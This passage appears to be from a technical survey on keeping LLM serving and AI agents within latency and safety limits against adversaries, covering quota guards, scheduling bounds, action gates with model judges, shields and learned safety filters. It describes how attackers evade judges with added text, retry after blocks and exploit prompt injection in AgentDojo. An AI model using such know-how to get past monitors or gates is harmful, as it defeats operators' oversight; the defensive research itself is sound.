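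The 95th percentile of latency is a property of all requests together and depends on how they arrive. In the simplest queueing model, with one server, Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, it is $\ln 20/(\mu-\lambda)$ for arrival rate $\lambda$ and capacity $\mu$. With a capacity of 9.6 requests a second, that is 1.9 seconds at 8 arrivals a second, 5.0 seconds at 9 and 30 seconds at 9.5. An attacker who raises the arrival rate from 8 to 9.5 requests a second therefore multiplies the percentile by 16, although no single admission decision causes the increase.

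The operator can enforce a 95th-percentile latency limit by ensuring that every admitted request meets its deadline. Otherwise, the operator has to predict whether the limit will be met. Tsai tested a method that predicts from measured service times whether a configuration will meet its service-level objective (SLO). In 1,320 combinations of configuration and deadline, derived from 120 hardware runs, 96.9% of the combinations the method accepted met the SLO. In the contested cases near full capacity, only 16.7% of the accepted combinations met it. Using the 99th percentile of service times instead of the median eliminated false acceptances, but the method then rejected 18.6% of the combinations that would have met the SLO.

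Percentiles within a single answer are easier to enforce. *VelServe* (2026) limits the 99th percentile of the gaps between tokens separately for each request. An answer with 400 gaps can have about four over the limit, and a scheduler can count them as the model generates the answer. A speech synthesiser has to wait at every long gap, so *VelServe* also reports a stricter version in which no gap may exceed the limit. *VelServe*'s deadline for the first token is later for longer prompts. If a prompt takes ten seconds to process on an idle machine, for example, the first token is due within 30 seconds.

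### How a rate limit bounds the wait

A common rate limiter holds up to $b$ permits and gains $r$ new ones per second. Each request uses one permit, so at most $b+rt$ requests get through in any $t$ seconds. If the servers process $\mu$ requests a second and have been busy for $t$ seconds, the backlog is at most

$$b+rt-\mu t,$$

which never exceeds $b$ as long as $r\le\mu$. If the servers work in order of arrival, a new request waits at most $b/\mu$. With a burst of 12 requests, a sustained rate of 8 a second and a capacity of 9.6 a second, this bound is $12/9.6=1.25$ seconds. Even if the attacker keeps sending at the full rate, the backlog clears after $12/1.6=7.5$ seconds.

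The calculation involves no probabilities. The attacker can do the most harm by sending all 12 requests at once, and gains nothing more by watching the controller.

But this is a *fluid* bound, which assumes that the servers can divide requests into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose instead that the server handles four requests at a time and needs 0.417 seconds for each, which is the same capacity. A burst of 12 then takes three rounds and finishes after 1.25 seconds. The limiter lets in a thirteenth request 0.125 seconds after the burst arrives. That request has to wait for a fourth round, so it finishes 1.54 seconds after it arrived. If four other requests had started just before the burst and the server can't interrupt them, the thirteenth takes 1.96 seconds. A promise of 1.25 seconds would fail in both cases.

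Tsai rejects a fluid bound for this reason and counts whole rounds. If the gateway admits at most $B$ protected requests per window, the server runs $C$ at a time and none takes longer than $s_{\max}$, the latency of a protected request is at most

$$s_{\max}\left(1+\left\lceil \frac{B}{C}\right\rceil\right).$$

The 1 in the bound accounts for a request that is already running when the protected one arrives. The bound also requires that the reserved work fits within capacity, $Bs_{\max}\le CW$ for windows of $W$ seconds, and that at most $B$ protected requests are ever waiting.

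### The assured-SLO guard

Tsai's guard protects a class of "assured" requests from mistakes by a learned controller. The controller may suggest which requests to admit, how to classify them and in what order to serve them, but the guard makes the final decision. The guard determines each request's class from the customer's authenticated identity before any learned component receives it, so a wrong classification cannot take away the customer's quota. It then admits assured requests up to the quota, whatever the controller suggests, and sends them to the server ahead of all others. The controller has no influence on the maximum answer length, the number of requests that run at once or the choice of hardware.

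In the main test, Tsai ran a model with 35 billion parameters on two V100 GPUs, with four requests at a time, answers of about 16 tokens and a deadline of 1.82 seconds. A learned component estimated latency to decide which requests to admit besides the assured ones, and Tsai made its estimates wrong by multiplying them by four different factors. None of the 2,880 assured requests in 40 runs were late with the guard, compared with 86% to 94% without it. The table compares these results with tests under other conditions.

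| Condition | Assured requests that were late |
|---|---|
| Guard, with wrong latency estimates | 0% |
| No guard, same wrong estimates | 86–94% |
| Same admissions as with the guard, but served in order of arrival | 71% |
| Guard with a quota of 8 a second | 69% |
| Guard with a deadline of 350 ms, shorter than the running time | up to 49% |
| Guard with a mixture of short and very long answers | 62% |

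Priority matters, since the same admissions without it left 71% late. The per-class quota matters just as much. Without a quota, vLLM's priority scheduling met a deadline of 1.28 seconds, but it missed 15% to 46% of deadlines as Tsai tightened them from 1.1 to 0.9 seconds. The guard still missed none. A fixed cap for each class did as well as the guard, but a single cap shared by both classes left 75% late. An operator could therefore get the benefit by adding two simple features to an existing gateway, priority and a fixed cap for each class.

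The result of 0 failures in 2,880 requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because requests within a run are not independent. Each of the four settings had ten runs without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per run. Tsai's bound doesn't guarantee the result either, because with a quota of six and $s_{\max}=0.66$ seconds it is 1.98 seconds, longer than the deadline. The guard met the deadline because the requests never arrived in the worst pattern. With a quota of four, the bound guarantees any deadline of at least 1.32 seconds if no request takes longer than 0.66 seconds. The longest assured request in the main test took 0.60 seconds.

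An attacker with an assured account could create the worst pattern by sending four requests at the end of one window and four at the start of the next. The eight requests would arrive almost together, and the last could take 1.98 seconds instead of 1.32. Tsai assumes that such backlogs do not build up. A rate limiter that holds at most four permits would prevent this pattern.

The failure at a quota of eight shows that capacity is hard to estimate. The queueing delay grew by about 190 milliseconds every second, even though Tsai measured a capacity of 9.6 to 9.7 short requests a second. If the guard admitted the full eight, the reported load of 1.19 times capacity implies that each request took about 0.6 seconds and the real capacity was about 6.7 requests a second. Server speed depends on how many requests run together and on what else is running. The 1.25-second bound above assumes a capacity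 of 9.6 and fails if the true capacity is below 8.

Tsai replayed recorded bursty traffic containing 72 assured requests. The guard refused 24 for exceeding the quota, and the 48 it admitted all finished on time. The failure rate is 0% of admitted requests or 33% of all assured requests. Whether a refusal breaks the contract depends on when each one-second quota window starts. If the customer's windows had started at a different moment from the gateway's, up to 18 of the 24 refusals would have broken the contract.

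The guard can serve the excess at low priority instead of refusing it. With a loose deadline, this cut the share of assured requests that were refused or late from 35% to 5%. But with a tight deadline, the share of quota requests that finished on time fell from 77% to 69%.

These tests used a component that was wrong in four fixed ways, not an attacker who searched for weaknesses, and they ran on a single small machine. The learned component also had no way to change the server's capacity. In a separate run that cut the server's throughput by 62%, only 3 of 120 assured requests finished on time with the original quota. With a lower quota, the guard refused 83% of requests and served the rest on time. An attacker who can reduce capacity can therefore still break the promise to complete assured requests on time, unless the operator notices soon enough to lower the quota.

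The trust boundary matters because many gateways take a request's priority from a label set by another component. When Tsai swapped these labels in a live deployment of a Kubernetes gateway with simulated model servers, five assured requests went from all on time to all late. The guard avoids this error by using the customer's identity instead, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen an assured customer's credentials.

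### Long answers and colluding accounts

A quota on requests limits work only if the requests are of similar size. On Tsai's machine, when four requests ran together, an answer of $\ell$ tokens took about $183+14.9\,\ell$ milliseconds, or 1.1 seconds for 64 tokens and 4.0 seconds for 256. With 256-token answers, the latency bound is 8 seconds even for a quota of four.

An attacker can ask for long answers on purpose. In the test with mixed lengths, long requests occupied the server's slots and made 39% to 51% of the short assured requests late, although the number of requests was within the quota. Tsai then counted each request against the quota by its answer length. Every request the guard admitted finished on time, but it refused 38% of those offered, and it needed the lengths in advance. In practice it would have to predict them, and *TimeBill* (2025) points out that length depends on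 both the input and the model. Counting every request as the longest answer allowed needs no prediction, but it reserves capacity that most requests will not use.

Attackers don't need an assured account to cause delay. If requests outside the protected class could run for 256 tokens, an attacker could fill the server with four of them just before an assured request arrived, and that request would wait about 4 seconds for a slot. The operator has to cap the length of every answer or be able to interrupt running requests.

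Per-account rate limits fail when one attacker controls many accounts. Suppose each account may send a burst of 2 requests and then one every 20 seconds. A hundred accounts send only 5 requests a second over the long run, within a capacity of 9.6, but their combined burst of 200 gives a fluid latency bound of 20.8 seconds. With 200 accounts, the sustained rate is 10 a second, which exceeds capacity, so there is no bound.

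A limit on the whole class would restore the bound, but the attacker could use up the shared quota at the start of every window. Latency would stay low for admitted requests, but most of them would be the attacker's. To protect each customer, the operator has to reserve a separate quota for each one and keep the total within capacity. With a server that handles 9.6 requests a second, the operator can reserve one request a second for each of nine customers. Everyone else shares the remaining capacity without a guarantee.

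### Worst-case scheduling

Even with a quota, latency depends on the order in which the server runs requests, and memory makes that order hard to choose. While a model generates an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value (KV) cache*. The cache grows with each token, and the server frees it only when the answer is complete.

*Online Scheduling for LLM Inference with KV Cache Constraints* (Jaillet, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares schedulers with an ideal planner that knows all future requests. A scheduler's *competitive ratio* is the largest factor by which its total latency can exceed the planner's. The paper proves that if an adversary chooses the $n$ requests, every deterministic scheduler has a ratio of at least order $\sqrt n$. *A Tight Linear Deterministic Competitive Ratio for Fully Online KV-Cache Scheduling* (D'Ambrosio, 2026) strengthens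 this result with a computer-checked proof that the best possible ratio lies between $(n-1)/12$ and $n$.

For example, suppose the cache holds 220 tokens, and in each round the server adds one token to every running answer. A request with a 1-token prompt and a 219-token answer arrives, and the scheduler starts it immediately. In round 110, the adversary sends ten requests with 110-token prompts and 1-token answers. None of them fits in the cache beside the long request, so they wait for it to finish and then run one by one. The total latency is 1,364 rounds. The planner could instead start the long request in round 12. That request would then use little enough of the cache in rounds 110 to 119 for the short requests to run beside it, and the total latency would be 286 rounds.

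The scheduler does 4.8 times worse than the planner. With a hundred short requests and correspondingly larger memory, it does about 41 times worse. Delaying the long request doesn't help the scheduler, because the adversary waits until that request starts.

The proof doesn't cover schedulers that use randomness or interrupt running requests. It also requires prompts that fill half the memory. An operator could forbid such prompts, but D'Ambrosio leaves open how much that would help. A competitive ratio doesn't limit latency, because an overloaded service can match the planner exactly and still respond late to every user.

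Jaillet and colleagues' own scheduler starts the requests with the shortest predicted answers first, after checking that there will be enough memory until each one finishes. Its ratio stays below a constant if all requests arrive at once with prompts of equal length, predictions are accurate to within a constant factor, and memory can hold at least two of the largest requests. With exact predictions, the constants in the proof give a bound of 9,216, though the researchers did not try to make it small. In simulations with random arrivals, the scheduler's latency was on average only 4.7% above the planner's. An attacker could keep long requests waiting indefinitely by sending a steady stream of short ones.

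A competitive ratio can also measure how much performance a system loses while meeting a latency limit. *AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) serves several AI agents on one GPU, where processing a long prompt can delay short answers that other agents need before they can continue. The system reserves part of the GPU for generating tokens. The paper bounds how much prompt-processing speed this loses compared with an ideal planner that must meet the same token-speed target. The bound relies on measurements of how speed depends on each task's share of the GPU.

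*Response-time analysis*, a method from real-time computing, gives limits in seconds. It adds up the longest time that all competing requests could take and admits a new one only if every deadline would still be met. Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi (2026) apply this to language models in *Formal Schedulability Analysis for LLM Inference*. According to Tsai, their admission test, Chronos, guarantees both the time to the first token and the time between tokens on a single GPU. Chronos missed no deadlines in simulation at ten times the load. It assumes that every answer has the maximum length and that its model of running times is correct.

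Such caution can leave a server nearly idle. Tsai adapted the Chronos test to a server that runs four requests at a time. When the test was strict enough to be safe, it admitted no requests with deadlines of 1.2 seconds or less, whereas the guard served six a second. Chronos itself may do better than this adaptation.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

If the operator already has a simple controller with acceptable latency, a learned controller can be required never to do much worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, define an *anytime-competitive MDP* for this purpose. Let $J_h$ be the total cost up to step $h$ under the learned controller, and $J_h^\dagger$ the total the baseline would have had under the same conditions. The constraint is

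$$J_h\le(1+\lambda)J_h^\dagger+hb\quad\text{for every step } h,$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ set how much extra cost the operator accepts. If the cost is seconds of delay, the baseline would have accumulated 100 after 50 steps, $\lambda=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, then the learned controller may have accumulated at most 120. Unlike the limit in an ordinary CMDP, this one applies at every step of every run.

The controller cannot observe $J_h^\dagger$, because it never sees what the baseline would have done. It therefore limits how far each action may depart from the baseline's choice in the current state. The method has four steps:

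1. Calculate how much a departure now could add to the cost of this step and all later ones.
2. Subtract the possible effects of earlier departures from the allowance.
3. If the learned action fits within what remains, use it. Otherwise, use the closest action that does.
4. Observe the actual cost and update the allowance.

The method works only if small changes in states and actions have small effects on costs and later states, and the operator knows how large those effects can be. It also needs a baseline under which the effects of a disturbance on later states stay within a known bound. The faster those effects fade, the more the learned controller may depart from the baseline. Suppose a departure of size 1 adds at most 1 to the cost in the current step and 1 in the next, and the effect then halves every step. With $b=0.2$ and a minimum cost of zero, the first action may depart from the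 baseline by about 0.07. If the effect never fades over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.0002, so the learned controller has to follow the baseline almost exactly.

A lightly loaded queue recovers quickly, but in an overloaded queue one extra request delays every request behind it until the queue empties. The learned controller therefore has the least freedom during an attack. The method also suits adjustable settings, such as the share of servers to keep running, better than a choice between admitting and refusing requests.

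The limit holds for every sequence of conditions that satisfies these assumptions, including one chosen by an adversary. But if the attack makes the baseline ten times slower, the learned controller may be ten times slower too. The comparison also ignores attacks that only the learned controller provoked, as external regret does. An operator who wants a limit in seconds still needs a baseline with a proven latency bound, such as a quota with priority.

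### Why results for random arrivals promise less

Most theory on model serving assumes random arrivals and focuses on how much load a scheduler can sustain without its queue growing indefinitely. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) proves that schedulers that never leave usable capacity idle can achieve the highest possible throughput, although this fails for some workloads in which several agents depend on one another. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) derives conditions under which the queue stays stable when both computing power and KV-cache memory are limited.

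*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that if the expected workload exceeds the cache's capacity, no scheduler can stop latency from growing without bound. An attacker who can create that much load will therefore break any latency limit unless the gateway refuses requests.

The positive results are less useful because they concern long-run averages. Suppose an attacker's accounts are allowed to send an average of 8 requests a second, with no limit on bursts. They could send nothing for an hour and then 28,800 requests at once. The average is still below a capacity of 9.6 requests a second, but the last request waits 50 minutes.

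Practical schedulers have latency targets, but their tests usually replay ordinary traffic. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (Bari, Hegde and de Veciana, 2025) describes a scheduler that handled 26% more load than an earlier system while keeping the median time to first token below half a second and meeting a tail target for the time between tokens. A median can stay below half a second while almost half of all requests wait much longer, so an attacker who delayed only some customers might not push it over the limit.

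### How fast the controller must decide

Engines such as vLLM choose which requests to run before every pass through the model. With a target of 15 milliseconds per token, like the one MLCommons sets for GPT-OSS 120B, a scheduler that takes 15 milliseconds to decide could use up all of that time before the model runs. Jaillet and colleagues say that decisions must take only milliseconds, which rules out solving a linear or integer program each time. Exact solutions can also be impractical to compute because, as *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints* proves, scheduling is NP-hard when requests share parts of their prompts and each has a deadline for its first token.

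The linear program for a CMDP can still be useful if the operator solves it in advance and the controller only looks up the action. Rules that run during an attack need a limit on their own computing time. For a cache of $M$ tokens, Jaillet and colleagues' scheduler takes at most on the order of $M^2$ operations per round, regardless of how many requests are waiting, so an attacker cannot slow it past that limit by flooding the queue.

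A guard must make one decision per request, so at 10,000 requests a second it has a tenth of a millisecond for each. That is enough time to check an identity the gateway has already verified and reduce a counter. Learned choices can be slower, and INFRAMIND still worked well with load data up to ten seconds old. An attacker can choose how many requests to send in those ten seconds, but the rate limit above lets at most 92 through before the controller gets new data.

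## Which safety limits can be enforced against an adversary?

A program can hold an AI agent to a spending cap of \$500 a day, whatever an attacker persuades the agent to attempt, because checking the cap takes only addition. A rule about personal data is only as reliable as the classifier that applies it, because no program can check with certainty whether an email contains personal data.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the consequences of this difference for a *gate*, which allows or blocks each action before an agent carries it out. The running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A program can check the last two rules exactly, but the first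 needs a *judge*, a classifier (often another language model) that scores how likely an action is to break the rule.

### Rules a program can check exactly

An ideal gate blocks every violation and never interferes with an agent that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do both if and only if every violation becomes irreversible at a definite moment and the gate can recognise that moment from the actions so far. The spending cap meets both conditions, because the violation happens with the transfer that takes the total over the cap, and the gate only has to store a running total for each recipient and day. Tsai's enforceable latency promises also meet both conditions.

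The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment may interfere with an agent that would have complied, and allowing it leaves the gate no remedy if the confirmation never comes. The operator could instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce.

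The gate is guaranteed to enforce exact rules against every possible sequence of proposals, even if an attacker has read its code and fully controls the agent. It needs no model of the attacker and no secret random draws, but it does need correct inputs, such as a trusted clock for the daily cap. The rule must also limit what the operator cares about. With a daily cap of \$500 per recipient, an attacker with forty accounts can still take \$20,000 a day.

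Rules can contain mistakes too, so an operator would like to know before deployment whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this in general if the rules use two counters and can increase them, decrease them and test them for zero. A program can always answer it if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Daily caps meet these conditions because each day gets a new counter, but caps that restore the allowance after a refund do not.

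A large penalty in the controller's objective is no substitute for a gate. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, gives a simple example. A risky action earns $G$, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it causes a violation, which costs $M$. A controller that maximises expected reward takes the action whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{G}{G+M}.$$

An agent penalized for violations still takes every action whose chance of a violation is below about 0.1%, even if the penalty is 1,000 times the gain. In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson's system of gates allowed no violations of its strictest rules when the checks were exact. When Besanson added errors to the checks, violations increased with the error rate.

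### Judgements that can be wrong

A gate with a judge can err by blocking a harmless action (a *false block*) or allowing a harmful one (a *miss*). The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the gate with the fewest false blocks for any given miss rate. That gate blocks the actions whose scores are most common among harmful actions relative to harmless ones, and decides borderline cases at random. No rule or combination of rules can do better with the same information, so an operator who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs a better judge or more information.

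Judges make mistakes even without an attack. The limits that Chen and colleagues learned from labelled examples classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the language model. Judges can also be slow. Besanson estimates that a check that calls another language model can double the time of each step, whereas exact checks normally take microseconds to a few milliseconds.

Better records can sometimes replace a judgement with an exact check. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders. A judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version riskier in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest. If the system reliably recorded where each instruction came from, a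 simple program could make this distinction without a judge.

The threshold can come from *conformal calibration*, which works for any distribution of scores. For a target miss rate $\tau$, the operator scores $n$ known violations, takes the $\lfloor(n+1)\tau\rfloor$-th lowest score, and blocks every action with that score or higher. If future violations resemble the known ones, the average miss rate is at most $\tau$. The gate has to block everything if $(n+1)\tau$ is less than 1, so a target of 5% needs at least 19 known violations.

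Repeated attempts make the target much stricter. To keep the chance of any violation below 5% over 20 attempts, the gate must miss no more than about 0.25% of them. Calibrating it to that rate takes at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single actions brings the minimum back to 19, but future tasks must then resemble the calibration tasks from start to finish.

In Ray's main test, 23 judges scored 97 harmless instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Depending on the judge, a random attack goal scored higher than a random harmless instruction 66% to 86% of the time. With a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made every judge block everything, because it used only half of the attack goals, which is too few for that target. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attack goals but blocked 78% of harmless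 instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of attack goals, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, which is too high to confirm that it met the target.

Results were much better on a curated set of 60 tool calls. With a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of harmful calls and blocked only 3% of harmless ones. The share of harmless calls that must be blocked to meet a safety limit therefore depends on how clearly harmful actions stand out, and an attacker will prefer harmful actions that look harmless.

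### Blocking changes what happens next

An operator might evaluate a new gate by counting the actions it would have blocked in old logs. This can give the wrong answer, because an agent may behave differently after a block. Suppose two agents each make two proposals. The first proposal is a violation half the time, and if the gate allows it, the second is harmless. Without a gate, the two agents' logs look the same, even if the agents would respond differently to a block.

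After a block, however, one agent does something harmless and the other makes a new attempt, which is again a violation half the time. If the judge's scores carry no information and the operator tolerates no violations, the gate must block the first agent once and the second twice. On average, this blocks 0.5 harmless actions by the first agent and 1 by the second. The operator cannot distinguish the two agents using the old logs. Policy regret is hard to estimate for the same reason.

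If the operator has a model of how the agent responds to blocks, they can use the occupancy linear program to find the best gate. The state combines the gate's belief about the hidden situation, given its observations so far, with a flag for whether a violation has already occurred. The program minimises blocked harmless actions while keeping the probability of any violation in an episode below a limit. An optimal gate randomly picks one of at most two deterministic policies at the start of each episode.

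These policies weigh the future as well as the present. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, $w$ the cost of blocking a harmless action, and $\lambda$ the price of a violation. The gate blocks when

$$\lambda p-w(1-p)\ge\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is how much more the rest of the episode would cost after a block than after an approval. With $\lambda=9$ and $w=1$, the gate blocks from $p=0.10$ if blocking has no later effects. If a block provokes new attempts that cost 0.5 on average, it blocks only from $p=0.15$.

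Ray solved one small case exactly. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. High-scoring first proposals are violations 80% of the time, and low-scoring ones 20% of the time. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent tries again. The retry's score is uninformative, but the retry is a violation 60% of the time after a high first score and 2% of the time after a low one. If at most 5% of episodes may contain a violation, the best gate blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. It always blocks high-scoring first proposals and their retries. It blocks low-scoring first proposals 65% of the time and allows their retries. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks an average of 0.86 harmless proposals per episode, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

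To test gates in operation, Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with each of two judges and without a gate.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking most of the agent's work. The larger judge's improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the smaller judge's gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. The larger judge's gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes later behaviour. A test on old logs would have missed all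 of these attacks.

### What an attack does to calibration

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble past ones, which an attacker can prevent. Ray considers an attacker who can change what the judge sees by a limited amount, for example by adding a few words to a document, without changing the action itself. Let $\eta$ be the most that such a change can raise the miss rate, whatever the threshold. If the operator calibrated for a probability $\delta$ of any violation over $H$ steps, the probability under attack is at most

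$$\delta+H\eta.$$

The operator can restore the original guarantee by calibrating each step to $\delta/H-\eta$ instead of $\delta/H$, but this causes more false blocks. It works only if $\eta$ is smaller than $\delta/H$, which is 0.25 percentage points for a 5% limit over 20 steps. Ray found that adding a short piece of text raised the miss rates of most of the judges tested by far more than that.

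Even a small measured effect would not be enough, because the calculation needs an upper bound on what a better attack could do, and a test gives only a lower bound. In the extreme case, harmful actions receive the same scores as harmless ones, and a gate can catch every harmful action only by blocking all actions.

### Shields and worst-case safety filters

Checking each action separately can also fail when danger builds up over several steps. Suppose the safety limit allows at most 100 requests to wait for screening. The active screeners handle 10 requests a second, and the rate limit admits up to 30 a second. Extra screeners raise capacity to 30 a second but take three seconds to start.

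The backlog can grow by 60 while the extra screeners start, so the controller can guarantee the limit of 100 only if it starts them when the backlog is 40 or less. Waiting one more second could add 20 requests, so the controller may wait only while the backlog is 20 or less. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would allow waiting at a backlog of up to 80, and the backlog could then reach 160 by the time the extra screeners were ready.

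A *shield*, which control engineers call a safety filter, automates this reasoning. It starts from the set $\Omega_0$ of all states that meet the limit and repeatedly removes states from which the controller can't guarantee staying in the set:

$$\Omega_{k+1}=\{s\in\Omega_k:\text{ some action keeps the next state in }\Omega_k\text{ for every possible disturbance}\}.$$

When no more states drop out, the remaining set contains every state from which the controller can stay within the limit forever. At run time, a learned controller proposes an action, and the shield replaces it with a safe one if some disturbance could then take the system out of the set.

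A shield protects against an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory who sees every action, but like a robust CMDP, it gives no protection if the disturbances exceed the bounds the operator assumed. An attacker can also trigger the shield on purpose. In the example, 21 waiting requests are enough to make the operator pay for extra screeners.

### A learned filter for AI agents

A language-model agent has far too many states for this calculation, so Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a model to approximate it. They measure each state's margin from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

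The ReGuard filter is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to estimate this value and to choose a recovery action. Most filters for language models only refuse, which doesn't help a car that is heading for an obstacle.

In a simulated driving task described entirely in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter given the exact positions succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5%, and a model trained on another language model's judgments of single actions succeeded in 44.4%. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. It stopped runs before they failed but did not increase the number the agent completed. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much, because the monitor often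 predicted the failure too late.

The advantage was smaller in other tasks. When an agent had to bring a shopping cart below \$50 by removing at most five items, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training. When ReGuard advised a simulated driver, it raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

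Unlike an exact shield, ReGuard offers no guarantee. In the driving task it recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. It also learned in simulators with no opponent looking for its mistakes. Pandya and colleagues mention but did not test a worst-case version of the value, which guards against every state consistent with the agent's information.

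### Turning a budget into a limit for each step

A CMDP limits the expected total cost, so a controller may take an unsafe action now and compensate later, or in another run. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the total into a cap on each action. If the budget is $B$, the cost so far is $C_t$ and $T-t$ steps remain, the next action may cost at most

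$$\tau_t=g\,\frac{B-C_t}{T-t},$$

where $g$ is at most 1 and falls in dense or changing traffic. If the learned policy proposes a more expensive action, the shield chooses a cheaper one. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps and $g=1$, the cap starts at 0.1. If the controller spends nothing for 80 steps, the cap rises to 0.5.

This keeps the total within the budget in every run, because no action can use more than an equal share of what remains. Tomashevskiy's proof assumes that the caps add up to no more than the budget. They often add up to more when the controller underspends, but the result still holds. The budget part of the cap can't fall as long as every action respects it, because using no more than an equal share leaves at least as much for each remaining step, although the paper describes the shield as tightening when costs accumulate.

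The guarantee holds only if the shield knows each action's cost in advance and always has an alternative with a low enough cost. It also makes little sense when costs are either 0 or 1, because a budget of 2 violations in 100 steps becomes a cap of 0.02, which forbids every violation until the last two steps. Caps on estimated risk are more useful. At the gateway, a limit of 2 passes per 100 harmful requests becomes a 2% cap on the chance that each one passes, which gives the policy of full screening in 18/19 of congested cases.

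In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. With the shield, the rate was about 0.15% in steady traffic and 1.0% in the most changeable traffic. The test compared the shielded policy only with the same policy without a shield, so it doesn't show that a cap based on the budget is better than a fixed one. Some collision rates and minimum distances for the merging task share the same digits (0.1992 and 19.92, for example), so those results may contain copying errors.

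Other methods plan how to use the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state, calculates in advance when that budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) divides the budget among possible actions so that the total stays within it on average, and uses the action with the lowest estimated cost if nothing fits. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the cost estimates are, and an attacker could try to make them wrong.

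### Predicting violations from past runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts safety violations with a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the present one. Each state is described by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The transition probabilities come from past runs. At run time, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

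In simulated household tasks, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping it whenever the predicted chance of safety fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of tasks. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider struck a much better balance between safety and completion, reducing unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion only to 47.7%.

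In simulated driving, ProbGuard's results depended heavily on the threshold. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, but some warnings came less than half a second before the violation. At 70%, it warned up to 39 seconds ahead but raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, although by their own analysis they needed at least 185 to guarantee its accuracy.

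More data would not stop an attacker, because ProbGuard's chain describes how the agent behaved in past runs and doesn't change after deployment. Suppose one in fifty ordinary runs that reach a certain state end in a violation. ProbGuard rates that state as 98% safe and doesn't intervene, even at a threshold of 90%. But an attacker might be able to steer the agent from that state to the violation every time. A worst-case shield would exclude the state because a violation is possible from there, however rare it was in past runs.

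### The gateway with refusal

Without refusal, the gateway could not meet both of its limits (at most 2 harmful requests passing and at most 30% of congested answers late) against an attacker who chose the timing. Refusal lets it meet both, because a refused request doesn't count toward either limit. The table shows the best policies for congested slots when all harmful requests arrive in those slots. Each policy makes exactly 30% of congested requests late.

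| Refused | Fully screened | Lightly screened | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 44% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 58% | 22% | 5.0 |
| 34% | 59% | 7% | 2.0 |

With 34% refused, both limits hold for any timing, as long as the gateway fully screens everything in normal slots. In an ordinary period of 10,000 requests, the gateway refuses about 337, nearly all of them harmless. These figures assume that refusals don't speed up the remaining answers. If they do, the gateway can refuse fewer requests.

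The required refusal rate depends heavily on how the latency limit is defined. In the table, late answers are measured as a share of all congested requests, including refused ones. If the limit applies only to the requests that the gateway answers, the gateway has to refuse 79% of congested requests.

Retries weaken the harm limit too. An attacker who resends each refused request until the gateway screens it gets 3 of 100 through instead of 2. To prevent this, the gateway has to refuse 37% of congested requests and fully screen 18 of every 19 it accepts. Honest users will also retry, which adds to the congestion.

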